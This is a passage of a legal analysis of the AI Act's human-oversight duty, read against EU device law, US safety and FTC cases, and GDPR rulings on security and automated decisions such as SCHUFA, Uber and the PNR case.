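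The manufacturer of a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans and alerts the treatment team could require a radiologist to confirm every alert first. This would prevent some false alarms, but if confirmation takes 20 minutes, patients having a stroke lose time when treatment works best. If the delay does more harm than the false alarms would, the duty to reduce risk does not require the check.

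Annex I also sets an order of priority for risk measures. Manufacturers must first eliminate or reduce risks through safe design and manufacture. For risks that they can't eliminate, they must take protective measures where appropriate, including alarms if necessary. Finally, they must provide safety information, such as warnings, and training where appropriate. The Machinery Regulation has much the same order, so neither a truck manufacturer nor a device manufacturer can rely on a warning in the manual when a safer design would have removed the danger.

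A manufacturer can support human oversight at any of these stages. To counter automation bias, the manufacturer of the stroke program could hide the program's finding until the radiologist has recorded her own, which is a design measure. It could have the program sound an alarm when she dismisses a scan flagged as urgent. Or it could add a sentence about automation bias to the instructions. Adding the sentence would cost by far the least, but device law does not allow the manufacturer to start with that option.

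### The dispute over ISO 14971

The definition of "as far as possible" is fairly new and followed years of disagreement. According to BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, the older device directives required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, taking account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. They did not specify where a manufacturer could stop. In practice, manufacturers followed the international standard ISO 14971, which sets out a process for identifying, estimating and controlling risks. It let each manufacturer decide what level of risk was acceptable, and an annex described the British ALARP approach.

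In October 2010, a broad majority in a regular review of the standard favoured keeping it as it was. A month later, the European Commission formally objected to its use as a harmonised standard. *Medical devices* (2012), the new European edition from the standards body CEN, kept the international text unchanged but added annexes listing seven "content deviations", points on which the standard departed from EU law or might seem to. According to the annexes, the directives left no "room for economic considerations", so neither manufacturers nor notified bodies could use ALARP to take cost into account.

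Suppose a second sensor would add £200 to the cost of an insulin pump and cut the yearly chance of a fatal overdose from two in a million to one in a million. If pumps last four years, a million sensors would prevent four deaths. The British regulator values preventing a death at about £1.3 million, so the benefit is a little over £5 per pump, and even a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending only about £53. The manufacturer could probably leave the sensor out in Britain, but under the 2012 annexes it would have to fit one, at a cost of £50 million for each death prevented.

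Notified bodies and industry associations answered in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), warning that a duty with no limit could keep safe and affordable devices from patients. The table compares the two sides on five of the seven points.

| Question | The 2012 annexes | Notified bodies and industry |
|---|---|---|
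| May a manufacturer disregard negligible risks? | No, it must reduce all risks and weigh them against the benefit | It must identify and document every risk |
| May it set its own threshold for acceptable risk? | Not before it has reduced risks as far as possible | Yes, preferably based on recognised standards |
| May it consider cost? | No | Cost always plays some part, but a company must not trade safety for business advantage |
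| May it stop once a risk is acceptable? | No, unless further measures would not improve safety | Yes |
| Does information for users reduce risk? | No | Yes, if it tells them how to avoid a hazard |

The industry side had a good textual argument on cost. According to a recital in the 1993 directive, its requirements should take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection", which is hard to reconcile with ignoring cost entirely. But a recital cannot override a requirement, and this one allows for cost only as long as protection stays high. The working group behind the paper also had an interest in the answer, since it included staff from Philips, Siemens and Roche as well as certification companies.

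The paper set out several points at which manufacturers could stop reducing risk. They could rely on harmonised standards, then on other recognised standards or publications, and otherwise on historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art. They could also stop when further measures would not make the device safer. This is close to how British inspectors rely on good practice. The Commission did not accept the paper. According to the trade press article *How Far is “Possible” for Risk Management?* in BONEZONE, the Commission rejected all the cost arguments from manufacturers, notified bodies and the committee behind the standard.

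Legislators largely settled the dispute in 2017 by defining "as far as possible" in the Medical Device Regulation. The 2019 edition of the standard then dropped the annex that had caused much of the dispute, and BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* says the standard's principles are aligned with the new EU rules. The definition is a compromise that gives manufacturers a point at which they can stop reducing risk, but bases that point on the effect on patients rather than the cost of the safeguard. The Regulation also lists safety information among the ways to control risk and separately requires manufacturers to tell users about the remaining risks, much as the industry side had proposed.

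Under the 2017 definition, the manufacturer of the insulin pump could omit the second sensor if the sensor caused so many false shutdowns that patients were worse off. Its £200 price would not justify omitting it. The manufacturer might argue that a more expensive pump helps fewer people, but this is doubtful, because the ratio concerns the benefits and risks of using the device, not how many people can afford it.

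Providers of other AI products should not assume that this strict rule applies to Article 14, because "proportionate" is a milder word than "possible". But the dispute shows the risk of leaving such words undefined. The device directive dated from 1993, and manufacturers waited 24 years for a definition. For the last seven of those years, the Commission openly disagreed with much of the industry about what the law required.

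### Oversight of AI in medical devices

According to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI*, amendments that the European Parliament adopted in March 2026 would have ended the AI Act's direct application to products under all the laws in the same group as machinery, including medical devices. Parliament's position of 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), replaced those amendments, and the final act made the change only for machinery. Article 14 will therefore apply directly, from August 2028, to AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body.

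That could still change in part. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may include Article 14. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error as far as possible, taking into account what users know, which overlaps with Article 14's duty to help overseers interpret output. It would be harder to show that device law matches all of Article 14, including its provisions on automation bias and the power to override.

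The main official guidance, MDCG (2025), predates the amendment. It is a set of questions and answers endorsed by the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Act's board, both made up of member state representatives. It is not binding and does not represent the Commission's official position. It notes that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so manufacturers have to satisfy both device law and the AI Act, though they may combine the paperwork.

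The guidance says that human oversight can be part of ordinary risk management, for example as a "stop" button, and that manufacturers should then follow the usual order, starting with safe design. It does not discuss "as appropriate and proportionate", but it raises the question of what *level* of oversight is necessary and appropriate for a given risk. That fits better with scaling the five abilities than with dropping some of them.

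The guidance also says that the software of a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would leave the patient at risk. For example, a surgeon who instantly halts a robot halfway through closing an artery could cause the bleeding she wants to prevent. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the power to override a system "in any particular situation".

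The requirement of a "safe state" removes much of the conflict. The robot could respond to a stop command by finishing the clamp, withdrawing its instruments and handing control to the surgeon. She could still stop the operation, but a few seconds later than she asked. A robot that did not respond until the operation was over would be much harder to defend, because the guidance restricts intervention only at critical points. The manufacturer would have to identify those points in its risk assessment and explain why stopping there is more dangerous than carrying on. If the robot is closing the wrong vessel, however, finishing the step is the danger, so a rule that always blocks the surgeon during clamping would be unsafe. The manufacturer would need to compare how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it causes.

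MDCG also expects manufacturers to validate human oversight, along with accuracy and robustness, as part of showing that an AI device works. For the surgical robot, that should mean testing surgeons with simulated faults. Device manufacturers already have to produce clinical evidence and study how people use their products, so such a test would be less new to them than to a company that sells recruitment software.

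Home devices raise another difficulty. Device law counts anyone who uses a device as a *user*, including a patient with no medical training, but the AI Act's definition of *deployer* excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that runs a surgical robot must appoint competent people to oversee it. A diabetic who buys an AI-controlled insulin pump for home use is not a deployer. Unless a clinic runs the pump under its own authority, nobody has a duty under the AI Act to train or support her. The manufacturer has to design the pump so that she can notice a wrong dose and stop it by herself, perhaps at night and with low blood sugar.

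## United States safety law: "reasonably necessary", "feasible" and "reasonable"

A person mowing the lawn, like a diabetic with an AI-controlled pump at home, has nobody to train or supervise her, so the manufacturer has to design a machine that she can stop in time. In 1979 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) ordered manufacturers to fit mowers with a control that stops the blade soon after the user lets go. Manufacturers challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether such a control was "reasonably necessary". In later cases, US courts interpreted "feasible" and "reasonable" and reached very different conclusions about cost and about how specific a legal command must be.

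### A blade that stops when the user lets go

Judge Gee wrote in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980) that the blades of walk-behind mowers injured about 77,000 people a year in the United States. An estimated 9,900 of these injuries involved the amputation of a finger or toe. The injuries cost about $253 million a year, not counting pain or the lost use of fingers and toes.

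The most important part of the CPSC's rule was a *deadman's control*, which the user must hold while mowing. When she lets go, perhaps to clear wet grass from the chute, the blade must stop within three seconds. The CPSC expected this to prevent about 46,500 injuries a year. The rule also required shields that kept a dummy foot from reaching the blade, and a warning label.

The law required every part of the rule to be "reasonably necessary" to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. The court read this as a balancing test. It multiplied the severity of the injury by its likelihood and compared the result with the burden on manufacturers and buyers, such as a higher price or a less useful mower. The CPSC had to support its side of the comparison with substantial evidence.

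The whole rule would add $35 to the price of a mower, or about $4.40 for each of the eight years it was likely to last. Each year, about one mower in 520 injured somebody, at an average cost of $3,300, which works out to $6.35 per mower. The CPSC expected the rule to cut that cost by 83%, saving $5.30, so the buyer would gain 90 cents a year. The calculation left out pain and suffering, which would have widened this narrow margin.

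The manufacturers objected that owners would replace only an eighth of all mowers in the first year, so by their calculation a buyer would pay $4.40 for a saving of 70 cents. The court answered that the manufacturers had spread the benefit over all mowers. Only people who bought a new mower would pay for the control, and they would get its full protection at once.

John Hayward, a consumer advocate, argued that the three-second limit for stopping the blade should be two seconds or less, while the manufacturers argued that three was too demanding. In one experiment, five people took 2.8 seconds on average to walk from the handle to the blade, and 1.8 seconds when they hurried, so a three-second stop would come too late for some users. The court accepted the limit anyway, because faster brakes cost more and the rule did not have to protect everyone.

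| Part of the rule | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blade stops within three seconds | Upheld | Studies supported the time limit, and two manufacturers already sold such mowers |
| Shielding at the rear | Upheld | The manufacturers accepted that it was needed |
| Shielding at the discharge chute | Struck down | One known injury in a sample of 36, which was not random |
| Tests that shields are strong and do not catch on bumps | Upheld | They make the shields effective |
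| Warning label | Upheld | The CPSC had tested such labels, and they cost almost nothing |

The CPSC had no good injury figures for the tests of the shields either. But those tests supported a safeguard that the court already considered necessary, and weak shields would not show up in accident statistics until most mowers had shields. The court also accepted that owners would remove shields that kept catching on the ground. Similarly, the CPSC did not want users to have to restart the engine by hand whenever they let go of the control, because many would have disabled it. An override in recruitment software can fail in the same way. If a recruiter has to fill in a two-page form each time she disagrees with the ranking, she will probably stop using the override.

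The label survived partly because the same court had struck down the CPSC's warning signs for swimming pool slides two years earlier, in *Aqua Slide*. Those signs warned of paralysis without mentioning that the risk was one in ten million, and the CPSC had not tested whether they worked or merely frightened buyers away. A provider that wants to counter automation bias with an on-screen warning should similarly expect to be asked whether anyone has tested it.

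In *Southland Mower* the agency applied the qualifier, whereas under Article 14 each provider first decides for itself what is proportionate. "Reasonably necessary" limited what the CPSC could demand. After weighing what met that test, the agency set a fixed three-second rule for every manufacturer, and none could plead its own costs. The agency had already considered small firms when it exempted the largest mowers, partly because smaller companies made most of them in limited numbers.

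The burden of proof differs too. The CPSC had to show that each requirement was needed, and where it lacked data, as with the discharge chute, the court struck down the requirement. Three years later the same court overturned the agency's ban on a type of foam insulation for lack of substantial evidence, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) summarises. In contrast, a British employer bears the burden of proof itself, as does a provider under Article 14 unless it can rely on the presumption of conformity.

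### The Hand formula

The mower court compared its test to one "familiar in tort law", the law under which injured people claim compensation. The best-known version comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, so the missing precaution was itself a form of human oversight. Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

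B < P × L

For the mower, P is 1 in 520 a year and L is $3,300, so P × L is $6.35. B is only $4.40, so the precaution is required. But few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more accurate to compare B with the part of the loss that the precaution prevents. At 83% effectiveness that part is $5.30, which is still more than B, but at 60% it would be $3.81 and the precaution would not be required. The break-even point is about 69%. CPSC's *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers* stated an aim of preventing 75% of the injuries, which would leave a margin of only 36 cents if injury costs fell by the same share.

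The formula has no equivalent of the British "gross disproportion" test. Under that test, a disproportion factor of 3 would justify spending up to about $16 a year on the same mower.

The formula requires figures for the probability, the loss and the effect of the precaution, and for AI oversight all of these may be missing. The CPSC could estimate the probability because people who lose a toe go to hospital, and it collected data from 119 emergency rooms that it had chosen to represent the country. There is no such record of applicants who miss an interview because of a bad ranking.

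Suppose the CV ranker sorts 20,000 applicants a year and places 200 of them far too low. Suppose also that the €400,000 display lasts eight years and helps recruiters catch 80% of these errors, against 70% with written explanations. The display then costs €50,000 a year and catches 20 more errors, at €2,500 each. The company must compare that figure with how much each error harms the applicant. If one in twenty shortlisted candidates gets the post, the display changes about one appointment a year, and one candidate gains a job that another loses. The net financial loss to applicants from these errors may therefore be close to zero. Yet if the errors fall mostly on women or on older applicants, the law treats them as a serious wrong.

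The CPSC could safely leave pain out of its calculation because the rule passed without it, but a provider that leaves out unfair treatment may get the wrong answer. The formula is more useful for the warehouse truck, because people can count the injuries it causes and engineers can measure its stopping distance.

### Cotton dust and "to the extent feasible"

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", which begins with a tight chest on Mondays and can end in permanent disability. At least 35,000 current and retired American mill workers, or one in twelve, had the most disabling form in the 1970s. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in yarn mills to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It estimated the cost to the whole industry at $656.5 million.

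The industry had proposed 500 micrograms, at which about 25% of yarn workers would have had at least a mild form of the disease. At 200 micrograms, the figure was about 13%. A union wanted 100 micrograms, but OSHA thought mills lacked the technology to achieve it. The industry then went to court, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's costs and its benefits.

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits when setting rules for toxic substances. The law required OSHA to choose the rule that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible", and dictionaries defined "feasible" as capable of being done. The court reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting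 it was achievable.

The judges also compared other statutes. When Congress wanted a cost-benefit test, it said so, as in a 1936 law that allowed flood control works if their benefits exceeded their estimated costs. In the Consumer Product Safety Act, the words "unreasonable risk" and the legislative history supported balancing costs against benefits, which explains why the mower case came out differently. The history of the workplace law was evidence against such balancing. Senators had added the reference to feasibility because they feared that the bill might otherwise demand absolute safety and close every business in the country.

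Cost still had some bearing on whether a rule was "feasible". OSHA had to show that the industry as a whole could afford the rule and remain profitable and competitive, although some marginal firms might close. The rule therefore applied even to a mill that could not afford the ventilation.

The industry also argued that the law required balancing costs against benefits, because its general definition of a safety rule covered only measures "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. The court left open whether that phrase might require balancing for other kinds of rule, but held that it could not override the specific command about toxic substances. The court suggested that the phrase might stop OSHA from requiring five respirators if one protected a worker just as well. The same modest role for cost would fit "proportionate" in Article 14.

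OSHA later used cost in much this way. Its *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (1985) revised the rule for the textile industry to make it more cost-effective while keeping full health protection. The manufacturers' association and the textile workers' union made many of the same recommendations.

The court rejected one part of the 1978 rule, which required employers to protect the pay of workers who moved to other jobs because they could not wear a respirator. OSHA's lawyers argued that workers would otherwise hide their symptoms to avoid a pay cut. That is plausible, but OSHA had originally defended the guarantee mainly as a matter of fairness, and the court would not accept a health reason that the agency supplied afterwards. A provider that drops an oversight measure should likewise record its reasons at the time, because a justification that first appears after a complaint will be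 less convincing.

### The dissents in *Donovan*

Justice Brennan wrote for five of the eight participating justices in *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan*. Justice Stewart dissented on the evidence. OSHA had rejected the only study that estimated the cost of the limits it adopted. It relied instead on an industry estimate for weaker limits, reasoning that the estimate was too high for those limits and so would be about right for the stricter ones. Stewart called this unsupported speculation. He had a point about the method, but the error probably did not change the result, because the rejected study had found that even a cost of $2.7 billion would not seriously threaten the industry.

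Justice Rehnquist, joined by the Chief Justice, made a more fundamental objection, that Congress had unconstitutionally handed a decision about workers' lives to unelected officials. He thought "to the extent feasible" gave OSHA no guidance at all and called it a "legislative mirage" in which each member of Congress could see what he liked. Congress could have required, allowed or forbidden a cost-benefit test, but in his view it chose a vague phrase because it could not agree.

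The majority answered that people often dispute what a statute means, and courts resolve the dispute. That was enough to uphold the law, but Rehnquist may still have been right about how such phrases arise. The EU's negotiators may also have meant different things by "proportionate" when they added it to Article 14.

*Donovan* does not bind any European authority, but its method can be applied to European law. The court looked at what the legislators had written elsewhere when they wanted cost to be considered. The phrase "technically feasible" in Article 14(3) is narrower than the American "feasible", because it excludes even the question of whether an industry can afford the measures.

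### An order to be "reasonable"

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005 somebody, probably the billing manager, broke company policy by installing the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer. The program exposed a file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people, and in some cases their insurance details. A security company found the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, the security company arranged for the file to reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

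The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair" business practices. It concluded that LabMD had failed to provide reasonable data security. In 2016 it ordered the firm, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The safeguards had to be "appropriate to respondent's size and complexity", to its activities and to the sensitivity of the data. According to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order Does Not Challenge FTC Authority*, the programme had to include a risk assessment, safeguards against the identified risks, oversight of suppliers and adjustments after testing. The order was to last at least twenty years.

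A federal appeals court cancelled the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). Judge Tjoflat imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce it. The agency would tell a judge that LabMD lacked some measure, "x", and was therefore in breach. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC would say that it does. The judge could not use the order to decide who was right. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could ask for y and then z, until the court was running the company.

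The vagueness was more serious because a company that disobeyed such an order could owe up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. The court thought a company must be able to tell from an order what it has to do or stop doing. It would have accepted a narrow order to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs.

The imagined hearing is not entirely convincing, because judges and juries routinely decide between experts in negligence cases, and British courts apply "reasonably practicable" even in criminal trials. Tjoflat's better argument was that, to punish disobedience, the FTC would have to prove a breach by clear and convincing evidence, which is hard if the order does not say what counts as one. The ruling requires the regulator to be specific when it orders a particular company to improve. It does not prevent legislators from requiring reasonable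 security, since Tjoflat assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security had been unlawful.

### *Wyndham* and fair notice

Three years earlier, another federal appeals court had considered whether the ban on unfair practices was itself too vague to apply to data security. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp*, Judge Ambro (2015) recounts that hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham wanted the case dismissed because the FTC had never told companies which security measures they needed.

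The court refused because this was a civil law about business conduct and the court was interpreting the statute itself, so Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. The statute calls a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The court read this as a cost-benefit test that considers the probability and size of the harm and the cost of stronger security. This test is close to the Hand formula, and a company can apply it before anything goes wrong. It would leave some borderline cases, which the Constitution allows.

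The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network, did not encrypt certain customer files and let some users keep default passwords. After the second break-in at the latest, Wyndham should have seen that a court might find against it. A company with a more borderline case, such as one with a decent firewall and an arguable gap elsewhere, would have had a stronger complaint that the law was vague.

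The two decisions are compatible, because a company can have fair notice of a general duty without being able to tell whether it has obeyed a vague order. Still, *LabMD* threatened the FTC's usual practice. Business Law Today's *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”* describes the agency's earlier settlements as based on risk and evolving industry practice rather than fixed rules, and warns that courts might not enforce those settlements. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* notes that more specific orders would also give other companies a better idea of what the FTC considers reasonable.

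The FTC's data security orders became more specific from 2019. They kept the general duty to run a security programme but added safeguards that addressed the failures in each case, such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training. They also required senior managers to certify the company's compliance each year.

European authorities could face a similar problem with Article 14. If an authority ordered the maker of the CV ranker to provide "appropriate and proportionate" means of overriding the ranking, it would only be repeating the law. It could instead order the company to let recruiters reopen any ranking and to hold rejections until the next working day. The company would know what to build, and an inspector could check whether it had complied.

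## EU data protection law: "appropriate" security and real human review

The US Federal Trade Commission had to derive a duty of reasonable data security from a general ban on unfair practices. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) states the duty outright. Since 2018, it has required anyone who handles personal data to protect it with "appropriate" measures. The GDPR mainly regulates the organisations that use data rather than the companies that make their software, so it is not a product safety law. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has explained how a judge should decide whether such measures are "appropriate", and courts applying the GDPR have had to decide whether people who supposedly reviewed automated decisions really did so.

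### The factors in Article 32

The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Article 32 requires controllers, and the firms that process data for them, to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to people.

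Suppose a hairdresser and a clinic for sexually transmitted infections keep their appointments in the same booking software, and a specialist charges €5,000 a year to test it for weaknesses. The cost and the state of the art are the same for both. But a leak from the clinic could end a patient's marriage, while few people would mind a stranger knowing when they had their hair cut. The law therefore probably requires only the clinic to pay for the test.

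Cost therefore counts under Article 32 of the GDPR, which expressly mentions it. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted eight years later, does not mention cost, although the drafters could have copied the GDPR's wording. This supports giving cost only a modest role under Article 14. Even in the GDPR, a recital relates cost to the risks and the nature of the data, and does not mention the controller's budget.

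Another part of Article 32 supports providers who want to treat the five abilities in Article 14(4) as optional. It requires security measures to include, "inter alia as appropriate", four items, among them encryption, regular testing and *pseudonymisation* (replacing names with codes). A draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that controllers need not always use pseudonymisation. "As appropriate" therefore allows a company to leave out an item on the Article 32 list, and a provider could argue that the same words have this effect in the AI Act.

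"Inter alia", however, shows that the items in Article 32 are examples, and a controller that omits one must still reach a level of security appropriate to the risk. The abilities in Article 14(4) are closer to being the goal itself. If recruiters can't interpret a ranking, it is hard to imagine another measure that could replace that ability. The GDPR also has clearer wording for making a measure optional. Article 24 requires data protection policies "where proportionate in relation to processing activities", which makes the whole measure conditional and specifies what it must be proportionate to. The scaling reading of Article 14(4) still seems better, but Article 32 makes the optional reading more plausible than the AI Act alone does.

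### The hacked tax agency

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system and that personal data from it was online. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, known as VB, claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail or even kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

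The CJEU's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) was the court's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements, according to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024). The court held that the break-in alone did not prove that the agency's measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk and does not claim to eliminate it. It also requires them to be able to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every successful attack proved the opposite. By the same reasoning, one bad ranking that a recruiter missed would not prove that a CV ranker's oversight design breached Article 14 of the AI Act.

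The court then divided the assessment into two stages. A judge must first identify the risks of a breach and its possible consequences for people, including their likelihood and severity. The judge then asks whether the measures suit those risks, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the context. A controller can therefore argue that a measure is too expensive for the risk, but it can't cite the expense as a reason to rate the risk lower.

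Controllers have some discretion in choosing measures, but the CJEU requires national courts to examine the substance of that choice. They must look at what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what practical effect they had. If a company's policy requires staff to lock their screens, but nobody enforces it and half the screens stay unlocked over lunch, a judge who reads only the policy has not met this requirement.

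One passage of the judgment sounds stricter, describing the required measures as intended to avoid any breach "in so far as it is at all possible", which resembles the wording of EU machinery and medical device law. But the judgment also includes cost in the second stage, so the phrase probably describes the aim of the measures rather than the level every controller must reach.

SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* reports that the court's adviser, the Advocate General, wanted judges to balance the individual's interests against the controller's "economic interests and technological capacity", in line with the general principle of proportionality. The court mentioned the costs of implementation but not the controller's capacity. A small firm that argues it has a limited budget can therefore cite the Advocate General's opinion, but it has no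 clear ruling to support it.

### Who has to prove it

The CJEU also held that the agency, not VB, had to prove that its security was appropriate, even in a claim for compensation. The court based this on the GDPR, which makes the controller responsible for compliance and requires it to be able to demonstrate that compliance. An outsider can't easily find out how a tax agency configures its servers, and the court reasoned that putting the burden on claimants would deprive the right to compensation of much of its effect.

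Providers must likewise demonstrate compliance to authorities under the AI Act, but the analogy is weaker for a rejected applicant. The AI Act does not give her a right to compensation, so if she sues under national law, national rules will normally decide who has to prove what. A provider that complies with a cited standard is also presumed to conform with the AI Act, whereas under the GDPR a controller that follows an approved code of conduct can use this only as one "element" of its proof.

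The Bulgarian court asked whether an expert's report was both necessary and sufficient to prove that the agency's measures were appropriate. The CJEU held that no general rule could make such a report necessary or sufficient. A recent check by an independent authority might make a report unnecessary, and a judge may not simply adopt an expert's conclusion. Unlike the American judge in *LabMD*, the CJEU expects courts to reach their own view of expert evidence.

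The agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack. It would have to prove that any breach of its security duties did not cause VB's damage.

Two later CJEU rulings apply these principles to mistakes by staff, which are closer to failures of human oversight. In *MediaMarktSaturn*, decided in January 2024, employees of an electronics shop gave a customer's appliance and contract papers to somebody who had jumped the queue. The court held that this mistake did not by itself prove that the shop's measures were inappropriate, although it could point to negligence or poor organisation. In *juris*, decided in April 2024, a company kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it. The court held that the company could not avoid liability just by arguing that somebody acting under its authority had ignored its instructions. Nor could an employer avoid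 liability just by blaming a careless recruiter for a bad outcome, at least where the GDPR applies.

### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The examples in the recitals are recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still express a view, contest the decision and demand that a human look at it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

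Companies therefore have a good reason to involve a person, because a decision in which somebody really takes part is not "solely" automated. They also have a reason to keep that person's part as small as possible, since people are slow and expensive. Courts then have to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer "solely" automated.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had accused some of the drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, and they wanted an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision under Article 22, so Uber's duty to explain depended on whether a person had really made the decision.

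Uber claimed that one or more members of its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after software had signalled possible fraud, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary from a labour-law database. The court found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". There were also no examples or figures to show what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block.

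Uber lost the point because it could not show what the Kraków team's work achieved, much as the National Coal Board lost because it lacked evidence about its roads. The court did not find that the team did nothing. The most useful evidence would probably have been the number of drivers whom reviewers had cleared after the software flagged them, and only Uber could have produced it.

The Serbian law firm BDK Advokati reports that three of the four drivers won on their requests for information, while the fourth lost because he had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse. It concludes from the case that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU agency Eurofound adds, in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, that Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.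 In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling.

The Ola drivers asked about less drastic uses of their data. WageIndicator lists a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the software that allocated rides. The Court of Appeal treated such scoring and allocation as automated decisions too. A driver may lose a lot of income without being dismissed if the software offers him fewer good rides.

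### When a score is already the decision

The CJEU took a similar approach to credit scores eight months later. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only produced a number and that its customers made the decisions.

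The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court describing this gap as a risk of circumventing Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation of its formula, and the bank could not give her one because it did not have the formula.

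*SCHUFA* suggests that it isn't enough for the bank employee who signs the refusal to be competent and free to disagree with the score if she almost never does. This is because the court looked at how far the score determined the outcome, which is a more demanding question than whether she had permission to override it.

The ruling matters to an employer with 400 applicants whose recruiter reads only the top twenty. No person considers the candidate ranked 310th, so she is denied an interview because of her rank alone. This is very likely a solely automated decision, even though the recruiter chooses carefully among the twenty. The employer would then need one of the three legal grounds. Explicit consent is doubtful, because an applicant who wants the job can't easily refuse.

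### Reviewing matches on air passengers

*SCHUFA* sets no rate at which a reviewer must disagree, and a case about air travel shows why no fixed percentage would work. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data (*passenger name records*) to national police units, which search it automatically for possible terrorists and serious criminals. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that officials must review every match individually by "non-automated means".

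A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme, and the CJEU decided the case in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). According to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the campaign network EDRi, the court noted that the automated analysis wrongly identified five out of six of the people it flagged. EDRi thought this should have been enough to condemn the system, but the judges let it continue under strict limits, including proper human review.

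If five in six of 600 flagged travellers are innocent, a careful official should clear about 500 of them. An official who confirms 570 matches has wrongly confirmed at least 470, although a manager might cite the 30 people she cleared as proof of independent judgment. If one in fifty of a credit score's refusals is wrong, a reviewer who overturns 5% of them must be reversing some correct ones. A 95% agreement rate would be far too high in the first case and slightly too low in the second, so an organisation that wants to use its reviewers' record as evidence also needs to estimate how often the system is wrong.

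*A Directive altered beyond recognition* reports that the court requires member states to set out "in a clear and precise manner, objective review criteria" that enable officials to verify a match. When the official's conclusion conflicts with the computer's, authorities must give more weight to the official's. Such criteria make it possible to tell a reasoned confirmation from a reflexive one, because an official has to record which criterion the passenger met. They also help the passenger, who must learn enough to decide whether to go to court.

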